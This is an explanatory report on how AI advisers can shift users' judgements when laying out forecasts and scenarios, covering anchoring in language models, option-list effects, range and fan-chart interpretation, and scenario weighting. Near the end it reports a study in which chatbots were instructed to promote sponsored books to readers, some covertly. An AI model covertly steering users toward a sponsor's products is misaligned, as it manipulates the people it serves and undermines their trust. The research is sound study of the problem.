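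General warnings look less promising. In *An Experimental Study on Anchoring Effect of Consumers' Price Judgment* (Zong and Guo, 2022), some participants read that they might "be affected by relevant or irrelevant information" and should decide reasonably. Such a warning doesn't tell people which way the number has moved them or how far to correct, so it could also make them discount a sound figure. Encouraging people to try harder doesn't seem to be enough either. Payments for accuracy had no effect in the wheel-of-fortune experiment and little or none in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, although *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* associates incentives with weaker anchoring. The metastudy also found little or no benefit from a page break between the anchor and the estimate, so an adviser can't solve the problem by moving its figure to an earlier screen.

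Better evidence supports explaining where a number came from. In the metastudy, anchoring was weaker when the anchor carried less information about the answer, and the experiments with dice found no anchoring. People evidently can discount a number when they understand that it carries little information. For the water utility, the adviser could say, "I got 120 by assuming that use per head stays flat, and no local data support that assumption," which gives the planner a reason to shift their estimate less toward 120. If the adviser has ten years of meter readings behind the figure, saying so gives the planner an equally good reason to shift further toward it.

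## How the model's own judgement shifts with the prompt and the list

An adviser's figures can depend on what the user writes as well as on the evidence. Suppose the water planner writes, "We expect demand to grow by about 20% by 2040. What should we plan for?" The 20% is part of the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers. It can move the model's estimate toward 20%, much as a figure in advice shifts a person's estimate. If it does, the adviser builds its scenarios around the shifted estimate, and the planner reads them as a second opinion even though they partly reflect the planner's own figure.

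Suppose that without seeing the planner's figure of 20%, the adviser would have estimated 5% and added cases 15 points below and above. Its three cases would have been −10%, +5% and +20%, the same as set L. If seeing the planner's figure moves the estimate 40% of the way towards 20%, the estimate becomes 11% and the cases become −4%, +11% and +26%. The planner's 20%, which would have been the high case, now falls between the middle and high cases.

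If *a* is the fraction by which the adviser's estimate moves towards the user's figure, and *w* is the planner's weight of advice, then

planner's movement towards the adviser's unprompted estimate = *w*(1 − *a*)

With *w* at 0.5 and *a* at 0.4, the planner moves only 30% of the way from 20% to 5% and ends at 15.5% instead of 12.5%. Weight of advice doesn't reveal the problem, because 15.5% is still halfway between the planner's 20% and the adviser's 11%. The planner may also feel more confident, since the adviser seems to disagree by only 9 points instead of 15.

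Some of this movement may be justified. The town's population will grow by a fifth, so total use will also grow by 20% if use per head stays flat. A planner who explains this gives the adviser an argument for 20%. But a planner who writes only "about 20%" may have reasoned this way or may half remember the number from a meeting, which is not an argument for it.

### Anchoring in language models

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on a set of 100 questions called SynAnchors. For 60 questions, they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, then asked for the answer itself. For example, they asked whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords before asking how many it has. For the other 40, they put an irrelevant number before the question. In one case, they mentioned that a slot machine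 had stopped on 114, then asked for the weight of a pelican in kilograms.

Each model answered most questions 100 times per condition. A comparison question counted as anchored if the high and low anchors produced significantly different answers and the anchoring index was above 0.4. A question with an irrelevant number counted as anchored if the number changed answers significantly and by more than 20% on average. These are the results for six of the models.

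| Model | Anchoring index | Anchored after a comparison | Anchored after an irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

The two models that wrote out their reasoning before answering had the lowest indices, but comparisons still anchored them on about a third of questions. The researchers ignored the sign of each index, so a shift away from the anchor counted the same as a shift towards it. This makes the averages somewhat too high. Newer models have replaced all 11 models tested.

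Huang and colleagues tried simple remedies on two small models, with little effect. Telling the models to think carefully raised the share of anchored questions slightly in both. Asking them to set a standard for their answer before answering cut the share from 34.7% to 24.7% in Llama-3.1-8B but had almost no effect in Qwen2.5-7B.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six even older and smaller open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. It measured the probability each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%, so random variation between replies could not affect the result. The questions resembled the one in the wheel-of-fortune experiment and used the same anchors. The median shift across the models was 7.17 percentage points, an anchoring index of 0.13, compared with 0.36 in the human experiment. The comparison is loose because the human figure comes from a single question.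 The study is better evidence that anchoring exists in a model's underlying probabilities than of how large it is in a current assistant.

In November 2026, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether requesting several estimates removes the bias in much newer models. The models were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings, gpt-oss-120b and the older Qwen3-8B. The anchoring part used 50 factual questions, with a high anchor of 1.5 times the true answer and a low anchor of the true answer divided by 1.5. Each model gave either one estimate or five weighted estimates, which Jhang averaged.

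When the prompt described the anchors as random numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 had small anchoring indices even when asked for a single estimate. Asking for five estimates reduced the index from 0.946 to 0.338 for Qwen3-8B, which had nearly copied the anchor, but raised it from 0.039 to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120b, which had nearly ignored it. Jhang reports both changes only as descriptive averages.

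The study also covered four other kinds of judgement, including hindsight and the use of base rates. Of its 45 preregistered tests, some of which were designed only to detect whether a bias existed, 11 confirmed an effect in a particular direction. Only one effect clearly exceeded the size Jhang had decided in advance would matter, and it was harmful. When the prompt stated that an event had happened, the correct probability was 100%. Asking for five estimates made gpt-oss-120b fall short by a further 10.7 percentage points, but narrowed Sonnet 5.5's shortfall by 4.2 points.

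A follow-up experiment suggests that asking a model for weights changes its estimates. The request raised the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points, whereas using the weights instead of a plain average changed it by only about 0.05 points. Designers of AI advisers therefore can't assume that asking for a probability beside each scenario leaves the scenarios unchanged.

The small anchoring indices for GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 are encouraging, but they come from factual questions. A model that can recall the right answer doesn't need to rely on an anchor, and Jhang dropped the confirmatory anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini settings because the models already answered too many of the questions correctly. No model can recall water demand in 2040, so these results can't show that a current adviser would ignore the planner's 20%.

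Prompts without an anchor can also shift a model's choice. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. A sentence before the question presented the purchase either as practical, such as a routine replacement, or as a pleasure, such as a small treat. The average model chose the expensive product more than twice as often when the purchase was presented as a pleasure. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect.

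Much of that shift may serve users well, because someone who wants a treat probably wants the better product. The shift is harder to defend when the prompt adds only that the shopper is browsing a page sorted by price. Similarly, an AI adviser might recommend a cheaper option to a planner who describes a treatment works as "replacing an ageing plant" than to one who calls it "an investment in the town", even if both need the same capacity.

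### How one more option changes the odds

The list of options can also shift a model's judgement. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (October 2026), Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju reported a pre-registered test of Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The test used 299,463 calls to the model.

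The researchers used 2,500 short texts, such as messages to a bank, each with one correct label. For each text, they found the wrong label to which Jev gave the highest probability. They then offered Jev either the correct label and that wrong one, or those two and a third. The main results come from 647 texts for which Jev had given both the correct label and the wrong one a probability of at least 5% when offered the full list.

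Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, a third label would not change the ratio between the first two, which the researchers measured by its natural logarithm, the log-odds:

log-odds = ln(probability of correct label / probability of rival)

If two options have probabilities of 70% and 30%, their ratio is 2.33 and the log-odds are 0.85. If a third option then takes 10%, drawn proportionally from the first two, they fall to 63% and 27%, and the log-odds stay at 0.85. A shift of 0.3 in the log-odds multiplies or divides the ratio by about 1.35, turning a 70–30 split into roughly 76–24 or 63–37. For comparison, the invented planners' log-odds of choosing +5% over +20% differed by 1.02 between sets L and H.

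Jev often returns slightly different probabilities when it receives exactly the same call twice. Even a third option with no effect would therefore seem to move the log-odds a little. To correct for this, the researchers ran each version twice and calculated

squared excess = (observed shift)² − (*r*₂² + *r*₃²) / 2

where *r*₂ is the difference between the two runs with two options and *r*₃ is the difference between the two runs with three.

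The correction works because random error inflates both the observed shift and the difference between identical runs. The observed shift contains the error from one two-option measurement and one three-option measurement, so its square is too large, on average, by the sum of their variances. The squared difference between two identical runs averages twice the variance of one measurement, so half the sum of *r*₂² and *r*₃² gives the amount to subtract. If the true shift is 0.30 and each measurement has a typical error of 0.10, the squared shift averages 0.11 and the correction averages 0.02. Subtracting leaves 0.09, whose square root is the true shift. Without the correction, an option with no effect would appear to cause a shift of 0.14.

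After the correction, every kind of added option still moved the log-odds. The ranges cover the two main sets of texts, where run-to-run noise was 0.15 to 0.17.

| Added option | Typical shift in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Label from an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 |
| Label similar to the correct one | 0.26–0.31 |
| Label similar to the rival | 0.24–0.32 |
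| Paraphrase of the rival | 0.43–0.52 |

The unrelated label received at most 0.1% of the probability, yet adding it changed how the rest was split between the other two. Across all the banking messages, Jev's top answer changed in only 5–6% of cases for most added options, but in 15% when the added option was a paraphrase.

Almost all of the paraphrase's probability came from the label it copied. The correct label fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, and the wrong label's total rose from 34.4% to 36.0% when it was split into two versions. Splitting a category therefore raised its total much less than one would expect from partition dependence in people. An adviser that ranks plans with a model like Jev could still push a good plan down the ranking by listing it in two versions, because each version would score lower than the plan would alone.

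The shift grew as the researchers added unrelated labels, from 0.26 with four options in total to 0.39 with eight, 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. Strategic advice seldom lists more than eight plans, so the first two figures are more relevant.

Rajput and colleagues also asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option. This removed the dependence on the list, with no shift larger than 0.02. But taking the option with the highest "yes" score gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking Jev to choose from the list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69% using separate questions and 85% using the list. A likely reason is that seeing the other options helps the model tell similar labels apart. The researchers suggest using the full list to pick an answer and separate questions to get scores that users can compare across lists.

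Jev classifies text and doesn't write advice. Each message in the test had a correct label, whereas the best size for a treatment works depends partly on how the utility weighs cost against shortage. The test also didn't examine whether an option gains from being in the middle, which the researchers left to future work.

Other models may react more strongly. In an exploratory comparison, adding one option moved the log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10 in Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a small model that read the whole list in its prompt. Chatbots read their options the same way, but current ones are far more capable.

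### Whether models favour the middle option

Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models directly for the compromise effect and found it, along with the attraction effect and two other effects of the list. The list also affected the models' answers when the researchers asked for suggestions, or for the pros and cons of each option, instead of a decision. This is the closest of these tests to strategic advice. The researchers describe the match with human behaviour as qualitative, so the study is better evidence that GPT models show a compromise effect than of how large the effect is.

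Evidence on decoys, options added because they are worse than another, is more mixed. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (He and Liu, 2025) tested four models, all now old, and measured how much a decoy changed the share of choices going to the option it was meant to help. The share rose by 3.6 percentage points in GPT-4o, 12.8 in Llama3-70B and 10.3 in Llama3-8B, but fell by 38.5 in GPT-4o-mini. Part of this spread may come from the test materials. In the phone example, some of the listed values would make the decoy cheaper than the phone it was meant to help, or give it a longer battery life.

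In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, then added a decoy with a lower return and a higher risk than either. Their score is 1 if the log-odds between the original two stay the same, and 0.5 if they shift by 1.1. GPT-4o averaged 0.30 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.50, while the 12 models ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B.

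Most of these shifts look much larger than Jev's, but the models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. For some closed models, the researchers estimated probabilities from repeated answers, and random variation in those answers would lower the score. That variation can't explain Gemma's result, which comes from exact probabilities. Buchanan and Foster found that the added portfolio changed the strength of a preference more than its direction, so it should affect a recommendation mainly when two plans are nearly tied.

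A model may also choose compromises for their content. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) describes an experiment that added a compromise and a reframed answer to moral dilemmas with two original answers. People and most models chose the compromise most often, and some closed models did so in about half or more of their decisions. This result doesn't show a compromise effect in the formal sense, because the experiment never changed the list to make the same answer extreme. But a model that tends to choose compromises for their content could recommend the medium-sized works whatever other plans the planner mentioned.

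Position in the list is a separate influence. *Fragile Preferences* (2025), whose tests included comparisons of job applicants, found that models sometimes favoured whichever of three options came second. They also tended to favour the first when all three were good and later ones when all three were weak. Advisers usually list plans from smallest to largest, which puts the medium-sized plan second. If the adviser then recommends that plan, the cause could be its merits, its size relative to the others or its place in the list, and shuffling the list would change only the last of these.

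## Ranges, probabilities and whether to name a most likely future

An adviser can give a range instead of a single figure. If it writes that demand in 2040 will be between 90 and 160 million litres a day, the planner learns how uncertain the adviser is, but not whether 125 is more likely than 155. Readers then make their own, differing assumptions about which values are more likely.

### What readers take from a range

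*At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies of how likely ordinary readers think the different values in a numerical range are. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, participants chose from three descriptions. When they saw only a range, similar numbers chose "every value is equally likely" and "central values are more likely", and a small group chose "extreme values are more likely". People who were better with numbers chose central values more often.

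Either common reading could mislead the water planner. Under the invented probabilities from earlier, the most likely figure is 105, so a planner who favours the centre of the range expects about 20 million litres too much. A planner who treats all values as equally likely gives demand above 140 a 29% chance, although the only scenario that high has a probability of 10%.

People are less likely to think that all values in a range are equally likely, or that the extremes are most likely, when the range comes with a best estimate and a confidence level, which states how often such a range should contain the true value. But readers don't always focus on the best estimate. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment by Johnson and Slovic about a chemical in drinking water. The message gave the most likely risk of cancer as 1 in a million and the possible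 range as zero to 10 in a million. About half the participants thought the highest number was correct.

Dieckmann's team later found that people's motives and worldviews also affected how they pictured a range, though less so when a graph showed the correct shape of the distribution. A planner who wants the full-sized treatment works could read "90 to 160" as mostly high, while a colleague who wants to save money could read it as mostly low.

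The confidence level of a range also matters. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave 200 students ranges for the annual rainfall of imaginary towns. One town averaged 30 inches, with a 95% chance that any year's rainfall would be within 12 inches of that. The students then estimated the chance that a year's rainfall would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. If rainfall follows a bell curve, the answers are about 38%, 68% and 86%. Someone who spreads the 95% evenly across the range would say 24%, 48% and 71%.

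The students also saw 90%, 75% and 60% ranges that implied the same bell curve. They more often inferred a flat or overly spread-out distribution from the widest ranges. Rinne and Mazzocco suggest that the edges of a wide range are misleading because so few years fall there. Cutting two inches from each end of the 95% range lowers the chance that a year falls inside it only to 90%, whereas a similar cut nearer the average lowers it far more. A 60% range would extend about 5 inches either side of the average. Even if students assumed that years were spread evenly across that range, they would estimate a 36% chance of a year within 3 inches of the average, close to the correct 38%.

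In Rinne and Mazzocco's study, students who were better at mathematics were more accurate overall but more likely to treat every value in a range as equally probable, which is the opposite of what Dieckmann and colleagues found. The difference may be due to the tasks. Rinne and Mazzocco asked for quick numerical answers, and numerate students in a hurry may assign probability in proportion to an interval's width.

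Stating a range can also lead people to assign more probability to outcomes in or near it. Kostyshyna and Petersen (2025) surveyed 5,082 people from Canadian households in spring 2020 for *The Effect of Inflation Uncertainty on Household Expectations and Spending*. Some read a single figure for an inflation target or forecast, and others read the same figure with a range. Adding the range raised the probability people gave to inflation between 0% and 4%, an interval that included the stated figures, by 1.75 percentage points. The increase was 2.8 points for the Bank of Canada's forecast and 3.4 for professional forecasters'.

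Most of this was probably learning rather than steering. Before reading anything, the households expected inflation of 7.9% on average, when it was about 2%, and all the ranges were genuine. At first, people's expectations moved at least as far towards the stated figure when the forecast included a range. Six months later, though, the forecasts still lowered expectations only among people who had been given single figures. The exception was people with university degrees, who retained the versions with ranges better.

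The width of a range also affects how competent a forecaster seems. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews evidence that people take precision as a sign of expertise, provided it is plausible. An adviser that honestly gives a wide range may therefore lose influence to one that gives a narrow range without good reason. Giving only one end of a range can make a quantity seem large or small. Teigen notes that "more than 100 people" suggests a crowd and "less than 200" a shortfall, although both could describe the same meeting. "Demand could exceed 105" and "demand should stay below 160" could likewise push a planner in opposite directions.

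### Fan charts before and after a miss

A fan chart puts a narrow range and a wide one around the same central line, so it shows where outcomes are concentrated and how far they could spread. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and recommended that it stop using fan charts. In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) tested whether the charts work.

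In the first part, 300 members of the British public and 75 experts looked at invented inflation forecasts in randomly assigned formats. The experts included doctoral students, journalists, investors and central bank staff. These are the estimated shares of the public who answered correctly.

| Format | Identified the most likely value | Knew that values near the forecast are likelier | Gave the right probability for a band of outcomes |
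|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 80% | 54% | No probabilities shown |
| Line with a 99% range | 81% | 60% | 17% |
| Fan chart with 70% and 90% bands | 79% | 68% | 50% |
| Box-and-whisker plot | 74% | 59% | 42% |
| Speedometer dials | 86% | 65% | 42% |
| Dots for nine forecasters' best guesses | 78% | 60% | No probabilities shown |

The differences in the first column were not statistically significant, so the fan chart did not hide the central forecast. More than half of the public assumed that values near the forecast were more likely even when they saw only a line. The fan chart significantly increased that share, but a plain range did not. Among experts who saw a fan chart, 87% got this right. The public found a single line easiest to understand, followed by the fan chart.

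People misread formats without probabilities. Half of the public thought a single line showed little uncertainty, although it showed nothing about uncertainty. More than three-quarters inferred probabilities from single lines or dots, which don't contain any. The dots show how far nine forecasters disagree, and all of them could be wrong in the same direction.

In the second part, participants saw twelve years of inflation and forecast the next three. They then saw a central bank's forecast, as either a single line or a fan chart, and could revise their own. After that, they learned the first year's actual inflation, which differed from the forecast by a randomly assigned amount, and then saw an updated forecast. The paper reports 1,600 participants, but each person completed two rounds and the analysis uses 1,598 observations, which suggests about 800 people.

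Before seeing the central bank's forecast, 65% of participants were within half a percentage point of it for the final year. That rose to 90% once they had seen it, fell back to 65% after inflation missed the forecast, and recovered to 84% after the bank updated it. People who saw a single-line forecast were initially closer to it than those who saw a fan chart, but by only 0.03 percentage points on average. After a miss that took inflation away from the bank's longer-term forecast, the fan chart group stayed closer to that forecast, by 0.05 points on average and by 0.25 when inflation was far higher than expected. After the update, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

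McMahon and colleagues compare the fan chart to an insurance policy, which is fair if the comparison includes both the chart's slightly weaker start and its benefit after bad misses. Averaged over all the misses in the experiment, including lucky ones, the fan chart's advantage was about 0.01 points and not statistically significant. Whether it is worth the weaker start depends on how often bad misses happen. Staying close to the bank's forecasts was also the right response here, because they were the best possible given the simulated economy. An AI adviser with a poor model should lose influence after a miss, and a format that prevents this would not help the user.

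Fan charts also made people slightly less overconfident. Participants gave bounds that they thought would "almost certainly include the true value". At every stage, about two-thirds or more gave a range narrower than the range that contained the middle half of past inflation figures. If inflation follows a bell curve, a range with a 95% chance of containing it should be nearly three times as wide as the middle-half range. Fan charts with a 90% band widened people's ranges by about a tenth of the width of the middle-half range, while those with a 70% band had no clear initial effect. Some of the narrowness may be because participants were paid more for narrower ranges if these contained the outcome.

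The paper reports no results for scenarios and leaves them to later research. A set of scenarios that includes a severe case may reduce the effect of a wrong forecast in the same way, because it also shows readers that the central path could be wrong, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

### Finding weights for a set of scenarios

Fan charts show how likely different outcomes are but not what would cause them. Scenarios usually do the reverse. In *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to connect the two, called scenario synthesis.

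The analyst first chooses a reference distribution, a full set of probabilities for the outcome that doesn't assume any one scenario. It can come from a survey, a statistical model or market prices. Each scenario then needs a probability distribution, or density, of its own, because even if its assumptions hold, the outcome could differ from the published path. Authors seldom publish one, so the method takes the distribution around the central projection and changes it as little as possible to fit the scenario's figure. The analyst then mixes the scenarios:

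mixture = (weight₁ × density₁) + (weight₂ × density₂) + …

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. A computer looks for the weights that bring the mixture closest to the reference, using this measure:

closeness = ∫ *f*(*y*)*p*(*y*) / [*f*(*y*) + *p*(*y*)] d*y*

Here *f* is the mixture, *p* is the reference and *y* is the outcome. Suppose someone draws a value of *y* from either *f* or *p*, with equal chances, and an ideal statistician judges which one it came from. The measure is the average probability that the statistician gives to the wrong answer. Its maximum is 0.5, when *f* and *p* are identical and the statistician can only guess. If the best mixture scores well below 0.5, the scenarios have missed some of the risks in the reference. The 2025 method also adds an artificial "backstop" scenario with a wide spread, and a large weight on it suggests that the set is incomplete.

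A simplified version for the water utility uses three demand bands, three scenarios and two references, one from a survey of engineers and one from a survey of economists. All the numbers are invented.

| Demand in 2040 (million litres a day) | +5% scenario | +20% scenario | +60% scenario | Engineers | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 110 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 45% | 35% |
| 110 to 140 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
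| Above 140 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 25% | 15% |

Weights of 50%, 25% and 25% reproduce the engineers' probabilities exactly. For the economists, the weights are 25%, 75% and zero. The economists see a 15% chance of demand above 140, but the +60% scenario gets no weight because the spread of the +20% scenario already accounts for all of that 15%. A planner would be badly wrong to read the zero as meaning that new industry will not come.

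Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* that the weights are not generally probabilities. They are probabilities only if the same model produces the reference and all the scenarios, and the scenarios' assumptions cover every possibility without overlapping. Few sets of three or four scenarios meet those conditions.

In *Making scenarios add up*, Bank of England staff (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026) later applied the method to scenarios A, B and C from April 2026. Their reference was a survey of British firms' expectations for inflation one year ahead. B received nearly two-thirds of the weight, C a third and A almost nothing. By the staff's measure, the mixture matched 99% of the risks in the firms' answers, but only 87–89% without C. Scenario C therefore added something the other two lacked, even though few people expected it.

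These weights depend on whose expectations serve as the reference and which scenarios are available, so they don't prove that readers would have been right to treat B as the forecast. The professional investors whom the Bank surveyed that month expected inflation a year ahead to be closer to A's figure than to B's, so a reference built from their answers would probably have given A much more weight. When Brignone and colleagues compared projections for Bank Rate with market prices instead, A and B together received three-fifths of the weight and C two-fifths. Including Taylor's scenario T, which lies between A and B, could also have taken weight from B.

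The choice of reference can greatly change a scenario's weight, as Adrian and colleagues show with the Federal Reserve's scenarios from December 2007, the month in which the US recession began. The credit crunch scenario received a weight of 24% against a New York Fed assessment that implied a 25% chance that the economy would shrink, but only 1% against a survey of professional forecasters that implied a 7% chance. Even the 24% may be too low, because the method capped each scenario's weight at that of the central projection, and the credit crunch reached the cap. Anyone who used the survey to decide which scenarios to keep would have dropped the credit crunch, which was the most useful one.

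A scenario of a deeper fall in the housing market received about 1% in both cases because it was so close to the central projection that it added little to the mixture. The low figure is therefore not evidence of whether housing was a serious risk.

### Whether to name a central projection

Scenario synthesis can't settle whether a forecaster should name a most likely future, because someone must choose the reference. Taylor argues that a central forecast exists even if nobody publishes it. An analyst writes a scenario by changing something, such as energy prices or how wages respond, and must know what the change starts from. An error in that starting point carries over into every scenario. Taylor also argues that households, firms and investors need a baseline for interpreting news, and that if the central bank doesn't supply one, markets and commentators will.

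In April 2026 the governor publicly favoured B on the day the Bank published its unranked scenarios, which partly supports this. Readers who aren't given probabilities can still form their own, and partition dependence suggests that these will move towards giving each scenario an equal chance. Commercial forecasters often attach probabilities to their scenarios because clients want a single risk-adjusted figure.

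Many scenario planners refuse to name a most likely future, because they want readers to prepare for every future in the set and think readers who see a ranking will feel free to ignore most of them. Some central banks have also published scenarios without a central projection. As Adrian and colleagues describe, the Bank of Canada published two scenarios without probabilities in April 2025, because it thought that, with US trade policy so uncertain, any baseline would look more precise than it was. Armenia's central bank has replaced its central projection with scenarios altogether.

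Not every set of scenarios starts from a central forecast. In June 2020 the European Central Bank's staff wrote mild, severe and very severe pandemic scenarios before choosing which one to publish as the baseline. Shell's three scenarios about efficiency, cohesion and security also had no moderate version as a starting point.

Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "baseline". It can mean the assumptions an analyst starts from, or the future the analyst thinks most likely. Taylor's point about how analysts build scenarios applies to the first meaning and doesn't show that the starting assumptions are likely to come true. Taylor's own speech gives reasons to doubt that they will. The Bank bases its interest rate assumptions on market prices, which have predicted rates very poorly over the past twenty years. In February 2026, the Bank's central projection put April's inflation at 2.0%,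 but the actual figure was 2.8%, almost entirely because of energy prices the Bank had not foreseen. A planner who rejects central projections can therefore reply that forecasters should disclose their starting assumptions without calling them the most likely future.

Taylor's side replies that a finance department that needs one figure for a budget will pick one itself if the forecaster doesn't, and the forecaster usually knows more about the subject. This argument is strong when the forecaster has relevant data and a record that people can check. It is weak when reasonable models give different answers about which future is most likely, because the forecaster's pick then depends more on which model it chose than on any knowledge the reader lacks.

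An adviser may be able to forecast one part of a question but not another. With ten years of meter readings, the water adviser may have good grounds for saying that use per head will most likely fall by about 1% a year. It may have no such grounds for predicting whether a company will build a factory. It can then give 105 million litres as the most likely demand if the factory isn't built, and decline to say how likely the factory is.

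A forecaster that won't name a central projection can still say which scenarios are unlikely. For example, options prices implied that C's energy prices were extreme, so the Bank could have told readers that C was much less likely than A or B without choosing between them. When a forecaster has such evidence, treating all the scenarios equally to stay neutral can mislead readers.

How much the user needs to know about likelihood also depends on the decision. Sweden's central bank publishes an interest-rate path for each of its scenarios, so readers can see how it would respond to each without knowing which one it expects. The water planner needs only rough probabilities to choose a capacity. If shortage costs three times as much as idle capacity, as in the earlier example, building for +20% is the cheapest of the four plans on average when the probability of the +60% scenario is below 25%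 and the combined probability of the +20% and +60% scenarios is above 25%. Two experts who disagree about whether +5% or +20% is most likely could both accept those conditions and recommend the same plan.

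## How an AI adviser can lay out contrasting futures

Companies that train AI advisers publish rules about influencing users, but those rules mostly concern a model's aims rather than the layout of its answers.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the rulebook for the models behind ChatGPT, forbids a model from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". It counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as possible forms of steering. It also forbids lies of omission, defined as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. A model can still list three growth cases by default, with +5% in the middle, without pursuing an agenda or deliberately withholding anything.

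A more relevant OpenAI rule is that the factual part of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, so a planner who mentions 20% without giving a reason should get the same forecast as one who doesn't. Another is that models should give viewpoints attention in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them. This second rule works poorly for scenarios, because a factory with a 10% chance of opening would get a tenth of the space even if it affected the size of the works more than anything else.

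Two of OpenAI's defaults can get in the way of good scenario advice. Models should avoid expressing uncertainty in percentages unless someone asks for them, and they should usually attempt an answer before asking questions. Both are guidelines, so they can be overridden by users and by developers, the companies that build products on the model. A developer can also tell the model to argue for one side, and the user may not know. A firm that sells treatment works could therefore build an adviser that favours large ones, although OpenAI's usage policies prohibit some kinds of intentional deception.

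OpenAI revised its Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. The main changes described in its *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about a model's abilities, not how to arrange alternatives. OpenAI adds in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that only explicit instructions can override truthfulness and objectivity, and that its models do not yet fully follow the rules.

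Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Its summary describes high standards of honesty, frank advice, and treating users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. OpenAI is more reserved about some decisions. When a user asks whether a relationship is over, it counts a plain "yes" as a violation because the model has answered on the user's behalf. By default, its models also take no stance on most moral questions.

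The right size for a treatment works depends partly on facts and partly on how much risk the town should accept. An adviser can be frank and still leave the decision to the planner by recommending a size and stating the value judgement behind it.

### Order, labels and defaults

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. Some used a search page and others a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time. They also scored how well readers could identify the promoted books, giving zero to anyone who noticed no bias.

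| How sponsored books appeared | Readers who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Actively promoted by the chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Actively promoted, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Actively promoted, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

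When the chatbot listed the sponsored books first, their share rose about seven points above chance, which was not significantly more than in the search results. The chatbot's wording had a far larger effect. The warning and label reduced that effect by less than six points, a reduction that was not statistically significant. Designers should therefore worry more about how an adviser describes each plan than about which plan comes first, and should not expect a disclosure to cancel out slanted descriptions. However, these chatbots had instructions to persuade, so accidental slant in a briefing would probably have a smaller effect.

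Other evidence on order is mixed. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites eye-tracking and click studies in which people favoured the top search results. But when people chose between products in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), order made a difference of only 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The findings may differ because people often stop partway down a page of search results, which they are less likely to do with a short list.

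The order in which people read different sources may matter more. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four Amazon products as purchases for a friend. They rated each product after reading its description, then read an AI summary and some customer reviews in random order, rating the product again after each. The AI summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence either way. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes changed their ratings more. A planner who reads an adviser's summary before the meter readings may also give it more weight than one who starts with the readings.

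Defaults can have a large effect on what people choose. In a choice task reported in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), the probability that people chose an option rose from 51% to 88% when it was the default. An AI adviser creates a similar default when it offers to start work on one plan unless the user objects, although the task did not involve a chatbot's reply.

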